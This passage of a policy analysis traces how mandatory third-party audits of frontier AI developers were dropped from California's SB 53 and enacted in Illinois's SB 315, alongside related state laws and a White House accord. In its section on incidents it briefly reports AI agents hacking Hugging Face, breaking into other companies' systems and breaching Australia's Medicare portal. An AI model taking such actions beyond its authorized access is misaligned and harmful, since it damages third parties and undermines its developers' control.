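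At about the same time, legislators cut other provisions that would have helped outside assessors. The July text would have made developers disclose how much access an assessor had before release and what limits the company had placed on the work. The September text required only a summary of how much third-party evaluators were involved. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and the committee pointed out that this left outside testers and auditors without those protections.

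Newsom signed the bill at the end of September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. A developer that makes little use of third parties can still comply by describing that approach.

It is hard to tell who wanted the audits removed. The committee's analyses reproduce letters from opponents, but none of the letters contains an argument against the audit clause. The opponents quoted in the July analysis were responding to a version of the bill with no audit duty, and the trade associations quoted in the September analysis were responding to a version from which it had already been removed. The negotiations took place between the two hearings, and the published analyses do not identify who asked for what.

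The concession also seems to have earned little goodwill. In September the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations acknowledged that the bill had improved but still opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The Chamber of Progress was still opposed outright, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic did support the bill by then, and in its letter it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

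### The RAISE Act

New York legislators introduced a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in early 2025. It would have required large developers to undergo independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before both houses passed the bill in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating further changes.

The committee in California seems to have missed the removal of audits from New York's RAISE Act. In its July analysis of SB 53, it told members that the act had passed with third-party audits, and called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. It then cited the act's passage as a sign of how important auditing might be. It linked to an earlier print of the New York bill, which probably explains the mistake. The September analysis made the same comparison but no longer mentioned audits.

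This is an odd case of policy diffusion. California's legislators said they added the clause partly to catch up with another state, but that state had already dropped it. The case is also a warning to researchers who infer diffusion from the order in which governments act. Someone who compared only the final laws would find no audit requirement in either state and might conclude that neither had influenced the other on audits.

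### The objections and the replies

People who favoured audits had raised most of the practical objections themselves, years before any bill.

Brundage and colleagues suggested that the audited companies, large firms in the industry, or taxpayers could pay for audits. The California bills made the developer pay and limited the burden by covering only large companies. SB 53's audit duty would have applied to developers with revenues above $100 million a year, for which the price of an annual audit would hardly be an obstacle. But an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. Brundage and colleagues hoped that concern for their reputation would keep auditors honest, as they thought it helped to do in financial accounting. SB 53's maximum fine of $10,000 would have added little to that incentive, because a frontier developer could afford to pay much more than that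 for a favourable report.

The lack of an auditing profession was probably the most serious objection in 2025. Commenters on the working group's draft called third-party evaluation immature and doubted that there were enough qualified auditors. Legislators had heard the same about three other California bills on AI auditing, two of them by Bauer-Kahan. The committee replied that governments often have to help create a market that serves the public, and that a 2030 start date would give auditors four years to prepare. The reply has some merit, because few firms will train AI auditors until someone has to hire them.

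But the delay had drawbacks. The same analysis cited a projection that by 2030 some models would take 10,000 times as much computing power to train as models had in 2023. If that was even roughly right, the first compulsory audits would have examined companies whose products were very different from those they had when the bill was drafted. A distant deadline also encourages investment only if investors expect it to hold, and this one lasted less than two months.

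AI auditors had no agreed standards to apply. Brundage and colleagues conceded that there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems, and they were unsure whether licensing auditors was feasible given the variety of AI methods and uses. Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in fields from finance to food and found that nearly all of them relied on specific standards. An inspector who certifies organic food, for example, applies a federal definition of "organic". SB 53 had no such rule to draw on, so it made each company's own protocol the standard. This made audits possible immediately, but it gave companies a reason to promise little and to write vaguely. The incentive to be vague is presumably why auditors also had to report unclear passages.

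The trade associations disliked detailed protocols for a different reason. They argued in July that a developer should not have to keep using a safety measure it had published if a better one became available. An auditor who checked only for compliance might count the better measure as a breach. The problem looks manageable, because auditors would assess *substantial* compliance under the clause, and developers could revise their protocols as long as they published the change and a justification within 30 days.

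**Trade secrets and security.** The associations also said that publishing detailed cybersecurity practices would be like a bank putting the positions of its cameras online. This is a reasonable objection to publication but a much weaker one to audits. Brundage and colleagues had proposed auditors partly to solve this problem, since an auditor can examine secret material under secure conditions and tell the public only whether the company's claims are true. Under SB 53, the full report would have stayed with the company, and the summary would have been exempt from California's public records law. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they examined in other fields gave auditors some way to see confidential information. A company might still fear leaks, or an auditor who also works for a competitor, and the bill did not specifically address either concern.

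The weak point in the case for audits was therefore that few auditors existed in 2025, and they had no common standard to apply. The objections about cost and secrecy had fairly good answers.

### Were audits ever a fringe idea?

Audits were not a fringe idea among specialists, at least after 2020. Politicians' views matter more for the Overton window, and audits were acceptable to them too. Both houses of California's legislature passed a bill with compulsory audits in 2024, and a committee approved another in 2025 with no votes against. The governor's advisers recommended outside assessment. There is no sign in the committee's records that anyone treated Bauer-Kahan or Wiener as extreme for proposing audits, and the critics quoted there focused on other parts of the bills.

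The legislators were willing to support audits but also to drop them, perhaps because audits were, in Sabatier's terms, a detail that supporters could trade away. SB 53's sponsors wanted the public to know how developers manage catastrophic risks, and disclosure gave them most of that. Audits would have made the disclosures more trustworthy, but the bill still worked without them. Wiener had also just lost a more ambitious bill to a veto, so he had good reason to give up anything that might endanger this one. This explanation fits the order of events, though no published document confirms that it was his reasoning.

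Another possible explanation is that audits had expert support but few people who would fight for them. In the survey, 98 percent of respondents agreed that companies should commission audits, but that does not show they would have preferred no bill to one without audits. Schuett and colleagues had described a simple path by which such practices become law, in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators adopt the standards. They noted that the steps often overlap. California's legislators tried to write audits into law before the standards existed, which gave opponents a respectable reason to ask for delay.

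Bauer-Kahan comes closest to being the policy entrepreneur in this case. Her committee inserted the compulsory audits both times, and she had written two audit bills of her own. But a committee chair can insert a clause more easily than she can protect it once the bill leaves her committee. The 2030 start date, which her committee chose to give auditors time to prepare, may have made the clause easier to cut, since it would not have earned anyone money or made anyone safer for more than four years.

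## What verification of AI companies was enacted in 2026?

Illinois enacted the first state law requiring frontier developers to hire outside auditors, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier. Virginia had passed a law on independent verification organizations that spring, and California passed two laws on AI auditors in September. At the end of September, six companies promised President Trump that they would hire external auditors.

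Only the Illinois law requires an AI company to be audited. Virginia ordered a study, California made rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, and the companies' promise to Trump is voluntary.

| | Virginia SB 384 | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on | A state commission | Large frontier developers | A state agency and the verifiers it designates | AI auditors | Nobody |
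| Must an AI company have an audit? | No | Yes, every year | No | No | No, but six companies promised one |
| What the auditor checks | Nothing yet | Compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, including the company's own framework | Risks of an AI system, if someone asks for a check | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | The company's internal controls |
| Independence | Left to the study | No financial interest on either side; fee cannot depend on the result | Same rule on fees; no control by the company | No conflicting interests, no auditing one's own work, no job talks during the audit | "Independent external auditor" |
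| Who sees the results | Committee chairs get the study | The public, with redactions | The state gets a yearly report on the verifier's methods | The client | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Loss of designation | Removal from the state registry | None |
| Main dates | Study due 1 November 2026 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

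### The Illinois audit

SB 315, formally the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires audits of large frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memo from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), these are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audit requirement therefore exempts a small company with a very capable model, as well as a rich company that reaches the same capabilities without exceeding the computing threshold.

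From January 2028 these developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The law doesn't cover discrimination in hiring or policing, the main concern of Raji and colleagues.

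The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with a whole section of the law. Commentators usually describe the audit as a check on whether the company follows its own framework, but the section also lists ten subjects the framework must cover, requires a public report on each new model, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could fault a company that kept every promise in its framework but left out cybersecurity, or one that misled the public about a model's dangers.

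As under SB 53's clause, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but Illinois prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The bill text doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, so an auditor might still be lenient with a client to get its contract renewed.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the law. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions address much of the concern about leaks that SB 53's audit clause had left unresolved. They could also make a critical finding harder to defend, since the auditor may have no copy of the document it relies on.

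The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a client briefing by another law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The drafters must have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, because the bill exempts any unredacted copy in their possession from public records requests.

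Only the attorney general can sue. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a negligible share. A bad audit report does not keep a model off the market, whereas a missing certificate would have under SB 1047.

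The Illinois duty starts two years earlier than the clause California dropped from SB 53 in 2025, and it defines independence. It also makes most of the auditor's report public, whereas SB 53 would have given the attorney general a high-level summary. The Illinois law is weaker in that it leaves out companies with revenues between $100 million and $500 million, sets a lower maximum penalty, and does not require auditors to identify passages too unclear to check.

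### Virginia's study and California's rules for auditors

Virginia's law does little more than order a study, though Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification organizations, called it landmark legislation when Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in April. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gave the commission until 1 November to evaluate whether a framework for such organisations would be feasible. The commission had to consider, among other things, whether anyone can measure the relevant risks and what a framework would cost the state. It had to look into licensing only if it recommended a framework.

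This law requires nothing of AI companies, which may help explain why it passed 40 to 0 in one chamber and 84 to 14 in the other. Because these votes were for a study, they are weak evidence that the same legislators would vote for audits.

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a scheme for designating independent verification organizations. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating these organizations and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must show that they have technical staff, credible methods for measuring risk, and a way of handling conflicts of interest. The agency must also convene working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

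The law does not require developers to use these organisations, so a company is assessed only if it asks to be. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit to operate in California. A press release from McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" and credits the law with carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's expert group.

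The law gives companies a mild reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company could use the audit as evidence that it had been careful, but the court could still find against it. The public would learn little from the scheme directly, because the designated organisations report each year on their own methods and funding but need not reveal what they found at any company.

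An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July. The final law gives the work to an existing agency instead. The state Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 31 votes to 7 and the final one by 37 to 0.

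AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, imposes binding rules on auditors rather than on the companies they audit. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first join a public registry. Registered auditors cannot assess a system they helped build, or assign anyone who worked on the same matter for the client in the past 12 months. Their reports must list anything relevant that they could not examine. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final text and earlier drafts.

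Legislators softened this bill as well. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so the lead auditor could apply the week after signing the report. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2029.

Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, endorsed the two bills in June as "complementary measures". They fit together because SB 813 is meant to identify auditors with expertise in AI risk, while AB 1405 sets minimum standards of conduct for everyone who sells a compliance audit. Both bills regulate auditors, and leave demand for audits to come from other states, the federal government, and companies that want to reassure their customers.

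### The White House accord

Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed their accord on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported the main promises for the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company would adopt "robust internal controls", hire an external auditor to assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to review the internal and external auditors' findings. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already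 taking some of these steps or had promised them before. But the board committee is more specific than most of what companies promised the White House in 2023.

News reports differ on what the auditors are supposed to assess. Rugaber and colleagues report that the auditors will assess the controls. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. *Audit Cards* would call the first a governance audit and the second a model audit. Companies that want to keep the promise cheaply will presumably prefer a governance audit.

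The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

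The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the standards that the auditors will check. A company might find it convenient to ask its new auditor to help write them, but this would make the auditor less independent. California's AB 1405 forbids auditors from evaluating controls they materially designed, but only from 2029 and only in audits that concern state law.

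Auditors have noticed the gap. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would protect careful firms from competitors who do the work badly and charge less. Both auditors have a commercial interest, and established firms often like rules that newcomers find expensive. Still, the timetable supports their concern. The accord's auditors are due to be in place in 2026 and Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, but California's registration rule, the only one among these measures, does not start until 2029.

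Because the accord is voluntary, it cannot replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer comply by instead following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state designates as equivalent, but that document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

### Bills still pending

Several proposals in Congress would go further than the accord. DLA Piper's briefing describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from one Republican and one Democrat. It would have the federal government license independent verification organizations and require large frontier developers to hire them. That would combine the Illinois duty with the kind of auditor supervision California has begun.

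Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act borrows from the states in another way. Its July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk in much the same words as Illinois. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the new version with two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

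Some state legislators also want more verification. A California proposal would place auditors inside companies, much as the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators there. New York has two bills on the subject, S10373 and A11636, which sponsors will have to reintroduce if they don't pass before the two-year legislative session ends on 31 December.

### How a dangerous model can pass

A hypothetical company's framework contains a single test for biological weapons. Before each release, staff ask the model 20 questions about how to make a dangerous pathogen. The framework classes the model as dangerous only if it gives usable answers to all 20. A new model gives usable answers to 19, so staff class it as acceptable. A senior manager signs the record, and the company publishes an accurate summary and releases the model.

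In 2028, the auditor reviews the files and finds that staff ran the test before the release, applied the threshold as written, and showed the manager the result. The framework also covers all ten subjects on the law's list, so the auditor correctly reports that the company substantially complied with the law.

A competitor has set its threshold at 5 answers out of 20, and its framework requires a two-week review of any model that reaches it. Its new model answers 6, but staff are in a hurry and release it after nine days. On this test the model is much less dangerous than the first company's. Even so, the competitor's auditor has to decide whether the missing five days are a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million because the competitor broke its own framework. The easiest way for the competitor to avoid this next year is to promise less in its framework.

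A few provisions in SB 315 narrow this gap between checking compliance and checking safety. A company must describe in its framework how it takes account of national and international standards, but it can describe taking very little from them. The first company would violate the ban on false statements if it told the public that its model could not help anyone make a weapon, but a company that is honest about a foolish threshold would not. The auditor also makes recommendations, but these concern how the company can better ensure compliance, so recommending a lower threshold is arguably outside the auditor's job.

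Publicity is probably the better safeguard. If the framework gives the threshold, any biologist can read it and point out that 19 usable answers are plenty. But the law only requires the company to describe its approach to thresholds, and lets it redact details for public safety, so a critic might find only vagueness to criticise.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes more demanding audits. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and also evaluate its systems and practices against relevant outside standards. If they audited the first company above, they would have to ask whether 20 out of 20 is a sensible threshold.

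The report also grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels from 1 to 4:

- Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, roughly the best of what outside assessors do now. The auditor still depends a good deal on what the company chooses to provide.
- At level 2 the auditor sees more non-public information and looks beyond single systems to how the company is run.
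- Level 3 involves closer and longer access, so that the auditor has to take less on trust.
- Level 4 is continuous verification, designed to give the right answer even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor.

The report recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A high level means that an outsider has good grounds for believing the auditor's conclusion, not that the company is safe. An audit at a high level could conclude that the company is reckless.

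None of the 2026 measures mentions these levels, so placing them on the scale takes judgement. The Illinois law guarantees roughly level 1, since its auditor works once a year and largely from the company's own records. It does not require anyone to test a model, which level 1 would. However, it comes closer to level 2 in requiring the auditor to examine internal controls across the company and allowing requests for whatever is reasonably necessary. An auditor who pressed that legal right to access might be able to carry out a level 2 audit of governance. Levels 3 and 4 are not possible with an annual visit and restrictions on taking notes, unless a company agrees to more than the law requires.

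The accord might produce level 1 audits or something less, depending on the contracts that six companies sign with their auditors. If the auditors only confirm that written controls exist, the result hardly belongs on the scale. Virginia's study does not reach any level because it involves no audits. California's laws don't reach one by themselves either, although AB 1405's requirement that auditors list what they could not see would help a reader work out the level of an audit. The requirement would help more if the report went to anyone besides the client.

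### The argument for starting small

Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil rights and technology organisation. She told CIO Dive that safety audits are most effective when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations. She regards California's two laws as a small first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI expressed a similar view when Newsom signed the laws, and said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

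The Illinois law meets Bogen's condition only in part. It defines which subjects a framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise about them. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which frontier AI auditors, unlike accountants, don't yet have. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, nonetheless expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms.

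The trade groups that opposed SB 315 argued that this made compulsory audits premature. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the fullest reply. Like California's committee in 2025, the Center argues that a delayed start gives auditors time to prepare and that the law itself will help create them. It also defends limiting audits to whether a company keeps its own published promises, which auditors can check without agreement on how to measure a model's safety. Experts still disagree about that, so a law that made auditors certify safety would have them apply disputed tests.

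The case for a narrow scope seems stronger. A compliance audit catches a company that promises careful testing and then skips it under commercial pressure, though it doesn't help with a company that promised too little. It also produces people who have seen inside these companies and know which promises are meaningful, and legislators could later draw on them to write better standards.

The Center calls the accountability in the Illinois law "real, if modest", and wants other states to specify what an adequate framework must contain. In the meantime, it asks developers to publish concrete commitments. It quotes the line "we may also solicit external expert input" from an existing framework as an example of what an auditor cannot check, since a company complies with it whether or not it consults anyone.

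What companies do before the first compulsory audits will partly determine whether this small start grows into something better. SB 53's clause would also have given companies an incentive to write vaguely, but the incentive is stronger in Illinois because auditors need not report unclear passages. Customers, insurers and the threat of stricter laws may encourage companies to write more clearly. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early. A trial will show a company which of its commitments are hard to keep. The company can then improve its practice or delete those commitments, but it must publish any deletion and a justification within 30 days.

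## What made mandatory audits acceptable?

In September 2025, California's legislators cut mandatory audits from SB 53. On 27 May 2026, the Illinois House voted 110 to 0 to pass SB 315, which includes them. Five things might explain the difference: AI incidents, support from AI companies, the growth of the auditing industry, the example of other states' laws, and public opinion.

Dates can rule out some of these explanations. A cause has to come before its effect, and anything that explains why audits failed one year and passed the next should have changed in between. An explanation that meets both conditions could still be wrong, because Illinois and California differ in ways unrelated to timing.

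### The Illinois negotiations

State senator Mary Edly-Allen filed two bills on frontier AI in the Illinois General Assembly on 3 February 2026. *SB3261* (2026) covered chatbot providers as well as frontier developers and already included third-party audits. *SB3312* (2026) was nearly a copy of California's SB 53, and its official synopsis doesn't mention audits.

In April, senators heard nearly four dozen AI bills at two long hearings while legislators and companies negotiated in private. OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*). SB 315 came out of these talks in mid-May. Edly-Allen abandoned SB 3261 in favour of the new bill, citing "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. It is not public whose red lines these were. SB 315 kept the audits but dropped the rules on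 protecting children, which Anthropic had supported.

SB 315 then moved fast. It began in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory loans, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that senators replaced its entire text. They passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, six days before the House vote.

In committee, the Illinois Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his "next-door neighbor" from working as an auditor. Amendments then set out who may carry out an audit, what it should cover and how to protect confidential information (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, 2026). They also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency management agency had requested the changes. Curran became a co-sponsor and called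 the bill "a bold first step" (Governing, *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, 2026).

The amendments did not win over the trade associations. TechNet, which represents technology executives, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The day before the House vote, NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) asked legislators to remove the audit requirement, or at least to commission a study first, much as Virginia had just done. Part of the testimony attacked a definition of harm to children that seems to come from the earlier bill.

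The audit clause had disappeared in California without any published argument against it, but it survived in Illinois even though its opponents attacked it openly and at length. The arguments against audits were therefore hardly weaker in 2026, so the clause must have survived because something else had changed.

### Incidents and model releases

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 came too late to influence the vote. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to The Straits Times, reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had broken into other companies' systems put pressure on the White House in September.

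When people learned of an incident matters more here than when it happened. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026), the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Even if the breach had happened in April, news of it in September would have come too late to change a vote in May.

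Legislators in Illinois knew about Mythos, a model that Anthropic released in April to selected users only. It could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Scott Wisor, the policy director of the Secure AI Project, also told them that three leading developers had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Both examples were companies' own disclosures about what their models could do, rather than accidents.

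Mythos may have won some votes, or made it harder to vote no. But Edly-Allen had filed the audit clause two months earlier, so Mythos cannot explain why the clause existed. It also wasn't her main public argument for haste in May. She told Moore that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months, while Netflix had taken ten years, and that AI was like the "Wild Wild West".

Alarm about Mythos does not seem to have been enough by itself to make mandatory audits acceptable. Legislators everywhere heard about Mythos at about the same time, but a similar Michigan bill with mandatory audits was still not close to final approval when *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, went to press in summer 2026. This is weak evidence, since it is only one bill.

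### What OpenAI and Anthropic said

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Scott Wiener, arguing that frontier models needed federal rules rather than "a patchwork of state laws" and warning that companies might leave California. The bill required audits at the time, but OpenAI did not object to them in the letter. In March 2025, the company urged the federal government to override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025).

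OpenAI wrote to California again on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 still had its audit clause. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), was from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, to Governor Newsom. Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and already worked with the agency, so under this proposal it might never have needed a Californian audit. Legislators removed the audit clause within four weeks of the letter. However, Lehane did not mention audits, so the letter does not show that OpenAI asked for their removal.

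The first sign of a change came in January 2026, when OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California ballot measure on children's use of AI that included independent annual safety audits (KQED, *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). OpenAI had accepted compulsory audits in one area before Edly-Allen filed her bills and before Mythos.

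In Illinois, however, OpenAI first supported a different bill. SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, including those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, unless the developer had caused them intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling this a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, the bill with audits.

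By mid-May OpenAI had endorsed SB 315. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces testimony in which the company's representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, wrote that OpenAI did not support SB 3444's liability protection and that people had misread its silence on the subject. Her account is hard to reconcile with what a spokesperson said in April, when he or she defended the company's support for SB 3444 without disowning the liability protection.

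OpenAI has supported audits consistently since then. In June, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for a federal law with annual independent audits. In September, the company endorsed California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a specific federal bill with an audit mandate.

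Anthropic changed too, though less abruptly. In 2025, after the audit requirement had been removed from SB 53, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure. By April 2026 it was supporting Illinois's SB 315, which required audits. Anthropic claims to have been the first AI lab to support SB 315, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said that the bill built on what leading labs already did voluntarily. He cited safety frameworks, transparent reporting and whistleblower protection, but not audits.

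Company support therefore passes both tests, because it came before the votes and it was new. The rest of the industry did not follow. The Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, asked legislators to reject the bill on the day of the House vote. Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately reply when NBC News asked for their views.

### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states pass closely matching laws, companies treat these as a national standard, and Congress eventually adopts the same rules. He told Politico (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, 2026) that he had modelled this on data privacy, where technology lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress did nothing. He also said that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, so the only question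 was how.

If he is right, OpenAI endorsed the bill partly because it already looked likely to pass. A company that expects to lose has good reason to join the winning side early and influence the details. This makes it hard to say how many votes OpenAI's support changed.

OpenAI's motives are also in dispute. Genuine concern about safety would explain why it accepted a duty it could have fought. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, had expected the company to push for an Illinois law without audits, and told Politico he was pleasantly surprised. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin the year before over his work on SB 53, so he had little reason to flatter it. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a network of political committees that has spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. According to Transformer's *The campaign to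 stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the network's advocacy arm supported SB 315 only after the House had passed it.

OpenAI's wish for uniform rules fits more of the timeline. OpenAI wanted one set of rules when it opposed SB 1047, when it asked for federal preemption, and when it wrote to Newsom. It still wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once a federal law exists. In July, Lehane warned other states against "policy creep", meaning additions to the shared core of rules (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026).

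But a desire for uniform state laws does not explain support for audits, which Illinois required and California and New York did not. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained that the three states were supposed to be following one framework. A company that cared only about uniformity should have agreed with him, but Lehane counted audits as part of the shared core. Perhaps Anthropic's support for SB 3261 had made it difficult for his company to oppose audits without looking worse than a competitor.

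Some critics suspect that OpenAI accepted audits in exchange for limits on its liability, but the company didn't get the protection in SB 3444. In June it told federal policymakers that the law should not provide "blanket safe harbors". Lawyers had already told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI lost little by giving up that protection.

There is better evidence for a smaller trade, in which developers would accept audits in return for avoiding new liability. According to Munis, SB 3261 would have made developers liable for certain harms to children. SB 315 has no such rule and gives private citizens no new right to sue. A large developer can budget for an annual audit and a capped penalty much more easily than for lawsuits. However, no published document shows that anyone made this trade, and Anthropic had supported the child-safety rules.

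OpenAI may have had all of these motives. A desire for uniformity explains why it wanted a law in Illinois at all. Some mixture of safety concerns, competition with Anthropic and the modest cost of compliance better explains why it accepted audits.

### Did auditors now exist?

The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, gave the most direct account of why the audit clause stayed. He and House legal staff had discussed whether anyone could do the audits, and a working group of legislators had researched the question. He concluded that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do them, so "we were comfortable keeping it in the bill" (Capitol News Illinois, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

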